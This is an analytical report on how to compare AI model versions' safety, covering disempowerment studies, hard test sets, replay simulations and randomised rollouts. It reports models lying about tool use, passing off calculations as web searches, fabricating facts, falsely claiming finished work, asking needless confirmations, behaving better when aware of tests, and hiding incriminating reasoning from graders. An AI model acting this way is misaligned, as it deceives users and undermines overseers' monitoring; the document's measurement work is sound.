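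The columns have different baselines, so they can't be combined. For psychosis and mania, the new model's rate of undesirable replies was 35% of the August rate in real use, and 61% of GPT-4o's rate according to the clinicians. Dividing 61 by 35 would suggest that August's GPT-5 gave 74% more undesirable replies than GPT-4o. That could be true, but the division doesn't establish it, because the two comparisons used different conversations and graders.

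### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken users' judgement by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows whether the conversation harmed the user. They studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest.

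About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did roughly 5% of those about health. The rate was under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The chart description in Anthropic's summary gives a higher figure for relationships, about 9.5%.

These figures show how much the case mix can matter, though they don't compare versions. The week and the grader were the same for every topic, but several models produced the replies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling about 60% of the conversations. Anthropic's moderate and severe rates for the three kinds of disempowerment add up to 1.9%, so the overall rate is at most 1.9%. If 5 in every 100 conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points, or nearly a fifth, with no change in any model.

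An analyst couldn't apply Kitagawa's formula directly to the published topics, because it works only for groups that don't overlap. One conversation can belong to several topics, so software, education, business, science and creative arts alone add up to about 135% of conversations.

To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They graded more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, particularly from about June 2025, around the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released.

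The same classifier graded conversations with the same prompts every month, so a change of grader can't explain the rise. But the models, the users, the topics and the choice of which conversations to rate could all change. High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't fully explain the rise. More users also seemed vulnerable, though people may just have become more willing to talk about their problems.

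A better model can raise the rate of disempowerment potential among conversations that users choose to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 contain basic errors and another 40 show disempowerment potential. If a new model makes half as many basic errors and users don't rate the 250 conversations that now go well, 40 of 750 rated conversations show disempowerment potential. The rate rises from 4% to 5.3%, although the number of such conversations hasn't changed.

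The definition of disempowerment potential also counts what users do. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort value judgements if the user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude. A rise may therefore come from people relying on Claude more, even if its replies are no worse. Anthropic says that sycophantic behaviour has declined across its model generations, which can be true even as disempowerment potential rises in users' conversations.

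Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model version. They note that the rate rose over several months, which suggests that a release alone can't fully explain it. But a gradual rise, like the gradual lengthening of turns in Claude Code, is only weak evidence against an effect of the model. A more informative check would be whether the rate rose as much in conversations with older models.

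Conversations with disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, so a developer that tracked only approval might have mistaken the trend for an improvement.

### Test sets that become too easy

Testing every model on the same prompts removes the effect of changing users, but a test set stops being useful once every model passes it. By the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models had nearly perfect scores on its standard set of requests for prohibited content. OpenAI therefore also reported results on harder "production benchmarks", which contain longer conversations in several languages and resemble difficult conversations from real use.

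On the harder set, GPT-5's fast model did better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the replies on sexual exploitation and judged the violations low in severity. A change in users can't explain these declines, since both models answered the same prompts.

Two reasonable test sets can also disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares new voice models with the older ones behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. One test uses recordings from users who agreed to share them, and the other uses synthetic speech based on OpenAI's safety policies. These are the shares of safe replies for the full-size models:

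| | Real recordings: old | Real recordings: new | Synthetic prompts: old | Synthetic prompts: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The new model did better on emotional reliance with synthetic prompts and slightly worse with real recordings, though the decline wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, while the synthetic prompts present clear risks. A model may learn to recognise the clear cases without improving on the ambiguous ones.

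OpenAI warns that neither set of scores represents all voice traffic. It didn't weight the prompts by how often similar ones occur, and it built the set of real recordings around cases where the old voice models' replies weren't ideal. Choosing prompts this way can also distort the comparison between old and new models.

### Why the old version's failures make the new one look better

An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. This is called *regression to the mean*, and it affects any test set that a developer builds from an old version's failures.

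Suppose version 1 answers 10,000 risky prompts. On 1,000 of them, its weak spots, it fails half the time, and on the other 9,000 it fails 1% of the time. It therefore fails on 500 + 90 = 590 prompts, and these become the test set. Version 2 is no better. It also has 1,000 weak spots and the same failure rates, but only half of its weak spots are the same as version 1's. The expected failure rates are:

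| | All 10,000 prompts | The 590 chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, original answers | 5.9% | 100% |
| Version 1, new answers | 5.9% | 43% |
| Version 2 | 5.9% | 22% |

If the developer compares version 2 with the original answers, the failure rate seems to fall by 78%. When version 1 answers the prompts again, its failure rate drops to 43%, because part of its original bad result was due to luck. Version 2 still appears to fail about half as often, because the developer selected prompts that version 1 was especially likely to fail. If the developer had built the test from version 2's failures, version 1 would have looked better by the same amount.

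A fairer method is to have both versions answer the whole pool, select the prompts that either one failed, and then grade new answers from both. Two equally good versions would then get equal scores on average.

The scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are what one would expect if this bias played some part. The addendum compares the August and October models from the sensitive-conversations update and includes two new test sets, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. Unsafe replies fell by 90% on the new mental health set (from 72.7% to 7.4%) and by 95% on the new emotional reliance set (from 49.3% to 2.4%). They fell by 47% and 44% on the two older self-harm sets. On the nine other older sets, the change ranged from a 58% fall to a 12% rise.

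OpenAI had also built the older sets from difficult cases, but they existed before the August model's launch, so they were less likely to target that model's weak spots. Another likely cause of the contrast is that OpenAI trained the October model specifically to handle mental health and emotional reliance better, which should produce the largest gains in those areas. The falls of 65% and about 80% in actual use suggest that much of the improvement was real, though the other safeguards contributed to those figures.

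More recent tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, have the same difficulty. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a fixed set of prompts generated by attacker models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. In a separate article on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attackers had practised on Sol or its predecessors, part of that gap would appear even if Astra were as easy as Sol to jailbreak in other ways.

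OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed test from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data. This checks whether Astra merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. But it doesn't remove the selection bias, since that attacker may also have targeted earlier models.

Tests in which the attacker adapts to each model avoid most of the problem with fixed prompts, because the attacker can search for that model's weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models in OpenAI's tests of this kind, which is stronger evidence of real progress than the results on fixed prompts.

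### The case for hard prompts

Developers still have good reason to test models on hard prompts, because some of the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of these, and a developer would need about 10 million to find 1,000. With 1,000 such messages, a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. With ten, the developer would expect one failure or fewer from either version.

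Hard test sets also make grading easier, because the developer already knows what each conversation is about and the grader only has to judge the reply. In real traffic, the developer first has to find the relevant conversations among many false alarms.

Most importantly, the developer can run the test before release, when a failure can't hurt anyone. Synthetic prompts can also cover dangerous situations that a sample of traffic may not contain. The GPT-6 Astra tests, for example, include conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. If a model mishandles such a conversation, someone may die, so a developer has reason to fix the failure even if it would happen once in millions of conversations.

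A score on hard prompts gives little information about how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model that fails on 20% of hard prompts may fail on one in a thousand ordinary ones or one in a million, and only a comparison with real use can show which.

### Comparing documents from different releases

Developers warn readers against comparing scores across system cards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore publishes scores for older models alongside Astra's. But it may test later versions of those models than the ones it launched, so those scores may not apply to the models people used at launch.

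Some figures change after publication. Nineteen days after the Astra card appeared, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the original runs. On the same day, it added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. It has also dropped two older tests of *prompt injection*, an attempt to take control of a model through text from a web page or another outside source. OpenAI dropped them because recent models had nearly perfect scores, but readers now can't use them to compare Astra with earlier models.

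The choice of measure can change the result even within one document. OpenAI compared GPT-5's fast model with GPT-4o on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. The share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast model, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 44% lower.

The safeguards in place also differ between tests. OpenAI ran Astra's production benchmarks without the filters and other protections used with the deployed model, so those results measure the model itself. It left the protections for teenagers on when it tested replies to users under 18, and GPT-Live's voice tests include help from the stronger models it passes complex work to, so both sets of results cover more of the deployed system.

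Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, and states which of the two each test used. On ordinary safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It handled harmful requests better in both settings when given the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's own app, so customers who use the model without that prompt may get worse results.

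Whether Mythos 5.1 counts as an improvement also depends on which older model it is compared with. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A customer who moves from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 therefore gets a slightly worse model by this measure.

For the next release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price and replies up to 30% faster. Anthropic had also recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos. These changes wouldn't affect a comparison on fixed prompts, but in real use they could bring in new customers and new kinds of work.

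## Can replaying the same conversations through both versions settle it?

Before releasing a new version, developers can test it on ordinary requests using *replay*. They take real conversations that people had with the old version, cut each one off just after a message from the user, and have the new version write the next reply. Both versions then answer the same requests, in the proportions in which people sent them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this *deployment simulation* and have checked its forecasts against what happened after release.

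### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from the old version's recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the *opening*) and deletes the rest.
2. The new version writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as the developer can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
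4. The developer freezes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for the new version.
5. After release, the same graders mark a sample of the new version's real traffic, which shows how good the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues write $X\to Y$ for a replay in which model $X$ answers openings from model $Y$'s traffic. For a category $c$, such as harassment, $r_c(X\to Y)$ is the harm rate in the replay and $r_c(X)$ is the rate in real use. For example, $r_c(5.4\to5.2)$, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's openings, is a forecast of $r_c(5.4)$. The replay rate $r_c(X\to Y)$ corresponds to $R(i,j)$ in the earlier notation, which lists the two models in the opposite order.

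A model can also answer openings from its own traffic a second time. $r_c(5.4\to5.4)$ should equal $r_c(5.4)$ except for random variation, so any larger gap comes from an error in the replay itself.

The study covers four deployments of OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these come from two weeks of GPT-5.4's traffic, and about 200,000 come from each of the other three models. A GPT-5 grader checked one reply per conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and most of the other nine cover deception, such as inventing search results.

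The sample leaves out business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results therefore describe only part of ordinary chat.

### Which way will the rate move?

The simplest prediction for a launch decision is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay's predictions with those from OpenAI's production benchmarks, an existing test made up of hard prompts. The benchmarks cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three model changes give 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and the benchmarks did so in 7.

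Three of the six misses by the hard prompts concern extremism. No model failed any hard prompt in that category, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those three rows, replay's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts, although replay did detect the changes in extremism.

In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, replay got the direction of the change right 8 times and the hard prompts did so 9 times. Neither is much better than tossing a coin, though the direction also matters less when the rate barely changes.

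A developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so it needs to know how far to trust a replay that predicts a large change. The published rates allow a rough answer. In 12 of the 27 comparisons, replay predicted that a rate would rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. Replay also wrongly predicted that sexual content would fall by just under a third, a change slightly too small to count among the 12.

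### How close were the rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others. A forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare would also get a high correlation.

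The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show both how well and how badly the method can do. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
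| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted it to within 5%. The rate of calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, also tripled, but the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Replay against the assumption that nothing changes

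Before they looked at GPT-5.4's results, the team registered a test of whether replay would beat a very simple rival, the assumption that each rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real count of $K$ harmful replies out of $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

Replay scored better than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The study therefore does not support the claim that replay forecasts rates better.

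A few common misbehaviours determine this average. Replay would have won if fabricated facts had been left out. But it would have lost by more than twice as much without lying about tools, which it forecast well. Rare harms hardly affect the score, so the result is little evidence of how well replay forecasts them.

The team attributes this to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made assuming no change a good guess. Replay came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Both figures partly follow from how the categories were split, because the no-change assumption is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and always by less in the second.

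Replay did better against rates estimated from the hard prompts, with the lower score in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Those estimates were a weak baseline, because the team had to fit a line through only three earlier models for each category. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so its estimated rate was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

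The team doesn't treat replay's win over the hard prompts as confirmed, because it corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. It had registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the replay. It looked at the outcomes the next day and then found the mistakes, including a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them made replay look worse in both tests. To its credit, the team published all three rounds.

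### When use and replay disagree

In seven of the 27 comparisons, the rate in use moved one way and the rate in replay moved the other. All figures are per 100,000 replies:

| Change of model | Category | In use | In replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Sexual content | 69.4 → 53.0 | 58.4 → 65.0 |
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Self-harm | 5.6 → 5.5 | 5.8 → 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 |
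| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 → 24.9 | 14.8 → 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Violence | 11.3 → 11.4 | 10.0 → 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 |

The rows for self-harm and violence mean little, because the real rates changed by 0.1, far less than chance alone would produce with about 200,000 conversations. Sexual content is harder to dismiss, because replay got it wrong at every release.

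The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is the most striking case. In replay, the new model produced a third less disallowed sexual content than the old one. In use, the rate rose by two thirds. There are three possible explanations:

- **The traffic changed.** People may have sent GPT-5.2 more requests of this kind, or more insistent ones.
- **The system changed.** A new system prompt or filter can alter the rate in use without affecting a replay that runs under other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, reports a later replay of the model without its other safeguards and expects the real rates to be lower.
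- **The replay was unrealistic.** The same card admits that the estimates sometimes have "significant biases". Even the removal of identifying details from old conversations may have led graders to see fabricated facts that weren't there.

The first number in each replay pair in the table appears to be the old model's rate when it answers its own openings again, and the second the new model's rate on those same openings. If so, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 37.8 on GPT-5.1's openings and 100.3 on its own. The model is the same in both replays, and the second rate is close to the 88.7 in real use, so the most likely explanation is that the openings changed. The pattern is the same for violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.2's rate was 6.2 on the old openings, 26.2 on its own, and 24.9 in real use.

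This doesn't prove that users changed on their own, because GPT-5.2's openings also contain its earlier replies. If it had already gone along with a sexual role-play for several turns, its next reply was more likely to break a content rule. The team may also have changed its replay software between the two runs, which could explain some of the gap.

For harassment at the next release, however, GPT-5.2's replay was a third too low even on its own openings, giving 37.6 when the rate in use was 56.0. A developer who compared the forecast for GPT-5.4 (36.5) with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected harassment to fall by 35%. Comparing the two replays gives a fall of 3%. The real rate rose by 13%, so both answers are wrong, but the second is much closer because both replays were too low, probably for the same reason. A developer comparing versions should replay both, and never compare a replay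 of the new one with real traffic from the old one.

### Blame the openings or the environment?

Williams and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to divide up all their errors for GPT-5.4. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast is the product of two other ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}}_{\text{different openings}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic environment}}$$

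The openings factor compares GPT-5.4's replies to old and new openings in the same replay environment. The environment factor compares replay with real use, using openings from the same traffic. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which makes sense because that misbehaviour depends on how the browser tool works. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

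That is good news for the method, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the split covers only GPT-5.4. For sexual content, splitting GPT-5.2's figures in the earlier table the same way gives a factor of 2.65 for the openings and 0.88 for the environment. For violent wrongdoing, the factors are 4.2 and 0.95. Changed openings seem to have caused most of the problem at that release, so the GPT-5.4 result doesn't show that changes in traffic are generally a minor problem.

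### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues compared how much harm rates varied within each deployment, when no new model arrived, with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category, but the change between deployments was larger for the quarter of categories that varied most.

So a typical difference between two versions is no bigger than the changes that happen while a single version is in use. Only the larger differences stand out from those changes. A developer who compares one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new version.

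The finding has weaknesses. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so a model under one name was not always the same system. GPT-5.4 isn't included because it has only two weeks of data. Chance also inflates weekly variation when harms are rare. If GPT-5's roughly 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over their 14 weeks, the team would have found less than one self-harm case a week.

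Williams and colleagues now think that openings from the most recent traffic would probably have worked better. They had sampled from long periods, hoping to even out seasonal effects. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 in mid-March used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, so even the newest openings were almost six weeks old.

### Replaying conversations that anyone can download

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays correctly showed which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

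Surprisingly, such old conversations can still reveal a new model's misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll, who ran a companion study with five OpenAI models, point out that about two thirds of their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% were only a greeting. Yet when GPT-5.1 answered these openings, it showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the behavior didn't exist when people wrote them.

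The individual estimates are rough. In the companion study, 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates of a typical pair of successive versions may differ by less than a factor of two, so an elevenfold error would hide the difference unless it affected both versions equally.

Estimates from WildChat are least accurate for agent misbehaviour. For six categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. These errors are larger because WildChat contains short chats and almost none of the long tasks with tools that people now give to models. Even the "real" rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much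 less common than in Codex.

Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat ranking of models from several companies agreed closely with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misalignment. Of 55 pairs of models that appeared in both rankings, 53 were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because ordinary chats provide evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as overconfidence.

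The conversation openings in a public collection never change, so an outsider can test version 5 on the same openings that version 2 answered. But developers can also train on the collection.

### Tools that another model imitates

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent's next step may depend on files, web pages and services that have changed since the original run. A developer could give the unreleased model access to the live systems, but it might then leak data or delete files during the test.

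Williams and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response when the new model ran the same command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network;
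- a database of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To check the result, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this environment, its misbehaviour rates were also close to those in the real sessions.

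The second check is more persuasive. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and another judge might notice flaws that it overlooks. The simulator also has to invent more when the two versions behave very differently, because the original session is then of little use.

OpenAI has since used the method to compare versions directly. For the GPT-5.5 system card, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continued the same openings from internal coding sessions. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories. For example, it was more likely to treat existing work as its own or to start changing code when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor, and the rate of more serious cases was 0.01% for both models. Some of the openings came from an early version of GPT-5.5, which makes the comparison less dependent on situations that GPT-5.4 had created.

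In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the difference in flags may be because they missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

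### Does the model know it is a replay?

Models sometimes behave better when they can tell they are being tested, which can make test results look too favourable. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, whose format often reveals that they are tests.

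GPT-5.2 also rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with up to 26.8% in conventional alignment tests. In this respect, replays give much better evidence than invented scenarios.

### What one more reply leaves out

In the main study, the new version writes only the final reply, and everything before it happened under the old version. This can hide harm that builds up over several turns.

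Suppose 100,000 people begin a role-play with each version. With version 1, 10% of them then ask for something more extreme. Version 2 plays along more readily, so 30% do. Version 1 answers 2% of these extreme requests harmfully, and version 2 answers 1% harmfully. A replay tests both versions on the 10,000 extreme requests from version 1's traffic. Version 1 gives 200 harmful answers and version 2 gives 100, so version 2 looks twice as safe. In real use, though, version 2 receives 30,000 extreme requests and gives 300 harmful answers, 50% more than version 1.

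Something like this may have happened with sexual content under GPT-5.2, and perhaps with emotional reliance under GPT-5.4. Emotional reliance tends to develop over a long conversation, but in early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. A longer simulation needs a simulated user, and the extra turns add little if that user doesn't respond to the new model as real people would.

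The openings of old conversations also contain no new kinds of use. If version 2 is the first that can manage a user's bank account, nobody will have asked version 1 to do it. A replay can't show whether people check version 2's work less often because they trust it more. The team warns that its results come from a series of fairly similar chat models and are no evidence that the method would work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly.

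Replays can also miss rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Sampling more of the risky openings and reweighting the results helps only if the developer can guess which openings are risky.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. The team concludes that none occurred in more than about 2.9 in 100,000 replies, since at that rate it would have expected about 20 cases. This assumes that the audit notices any new kind that appears at least ten times. The only evidence that a replay can reveal a new kind before release comes from a retrospective test, which found that a replay would have exposed calculator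 hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, and that behaviour was fairly common.

### The question that a replay answers

When both versions answer the same openings from old conversations, the difference between their rates, $r(2\to1)-r(1\to1)$, estimates the fixed-population effect. This estimate applies only to the next reply, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the environment and the grader.

After the release, the developer can do the same with the new version's openings. Then $r(2\to2)-r(1\to2)$ shows whether the current users would get safer replies from the old model. Replay can thus supply the rates that a developer can't observe in live traffic. For sexual content, the published figures fill three of the four places:

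| | GPT-5.1 answers | GPT-5.2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's openings | 56.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2's openings | – | 100.3 |

The missing figure would help explain the increase in sexual content. If GPT-5.1 also produced far more of it on GPT-5.2's openings, the requests had become riskier for any model. Otherwise, the increase would be due to how GPT-5.2 handles those conversations.

Even with all four figures, we couldn't work out the total release effect. We would know that the openings changed, but not whether GPT-5.2 changed them or whether people would have sent the same requests to GPT-5.1 that winter. A developer who published only the replay could truthfully report that its new model produced a third less disallowed sexual content on the same openings, even though the rate in actual use rose by two thirds over the same period.

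## Can a randomised rollout isolate the model's effect?

A developer can run both versions in the same weeks and randomly assign each user to one of them. This can show whether people would have sent the riskier requests to the old model as well, which replay can't. Medical researchers test drugs this way, and software companies do much the same in A/B tests.

### What random assignment balances

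Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 10,000 of them are in a fragile state of mind that isn't recorded. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which of two versions each user gets, each version will get about 5,000 of these people. In 95% of such splits, the number is between 4,900 and 5,100. The coin toss also divides users about equally on every other characteristic they had beforehand, recorded or not, whereas risk adjustment can account only for recorded features. Holidays and news events also affect both groups at the same time.

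Small groups can still be unbalanced. If the test has only 1,000 users and 10 of them are fragile, those 10 will split 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time. The developer can reduce this imbalance by grouping users by known risk and randomising separately within each group.

Each user also has to stay on the same version throughout the comparison. If the developer randomised each conversation separately, most regular users would meet both versions, and one version could influence what they later wrote to the other. Stored memories could also carry over between versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse.

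### Counting harms per user

In the earlier role-play example, version 2 looked twice as safe in a replay but gave 50% more harmful answers in real use, because it led more people to ask for something extreme. A randomised test would reveal the increase because its results include users' reactions, so the test estimates the total release effect for the people in it.

The developer can lose this advantage by dividing by the wrong number. If it counts harms per extreme request, version 2 again looks twice as safe. Dividing by conversations can mislead in the same way if one version keeps people coming back:

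| | Conversations per user each month | Harms per 100,000 conversations | Harms per 100,000 users each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Version 2 | 20 | 30 | 600 |

In these invented figures, version 2 has 25% less harm per conversation but 50% more per user. The most reliable denominator is the number of users the developer assigned to each version, because neither version can affect that number.

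Random assignment isolates the effect of whatever differs between the groups, which may be more than the model. If version 2 also comes with a new filter, the test measures both changes together. To separate them, the developer can randomly assign users to four groups, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new filter.

### Small tests, held-back groups and staggered releases

Developers usually run A/B tests before launch, on a small share of users. After launch, they can continue the comparison by keeping a random 5% of users on the old version for some months. This *held-back group* shows what the old version's harm rate would have been in the same period. Because the group is small, the standard error of the comparison is about 2.3 times what it would be if the same users were split evenly.

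A third option is to release the new version in stages, for example to some business accounts in April and to the rest later. The developer can then use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in the early accounts with the change in the late ones over the same period:

$$\text{effect}=(R_{\text{early, after}}-R_{\text{early, before}})-(R_{\text{late, after}}-R_{\text{late, before}})$$

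Suppose these are the harms per 100,000 users each month:

| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early accounts (version 2 from 1 April) | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Late accounts (still on version 1) | 30 | 38 | +8 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 10 extra harms to version 2. Difference-in-differences attributes only 2 to it, because harms in the late accounts rose by 8 without version 2.

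The calculation relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the release, the early accounts' rate would also have risen by 8, to 48. But the late accounts' rate rose by 27%, and the same percentage rise would have taken the early accounts' rate to 50.7, in which case version 2 slightly reduced harm. When the groups start at different rates, the analyst has to choose between assuming equal absolute changes and equal percentage changes, and here that choice determines whether version 2 looks safer.

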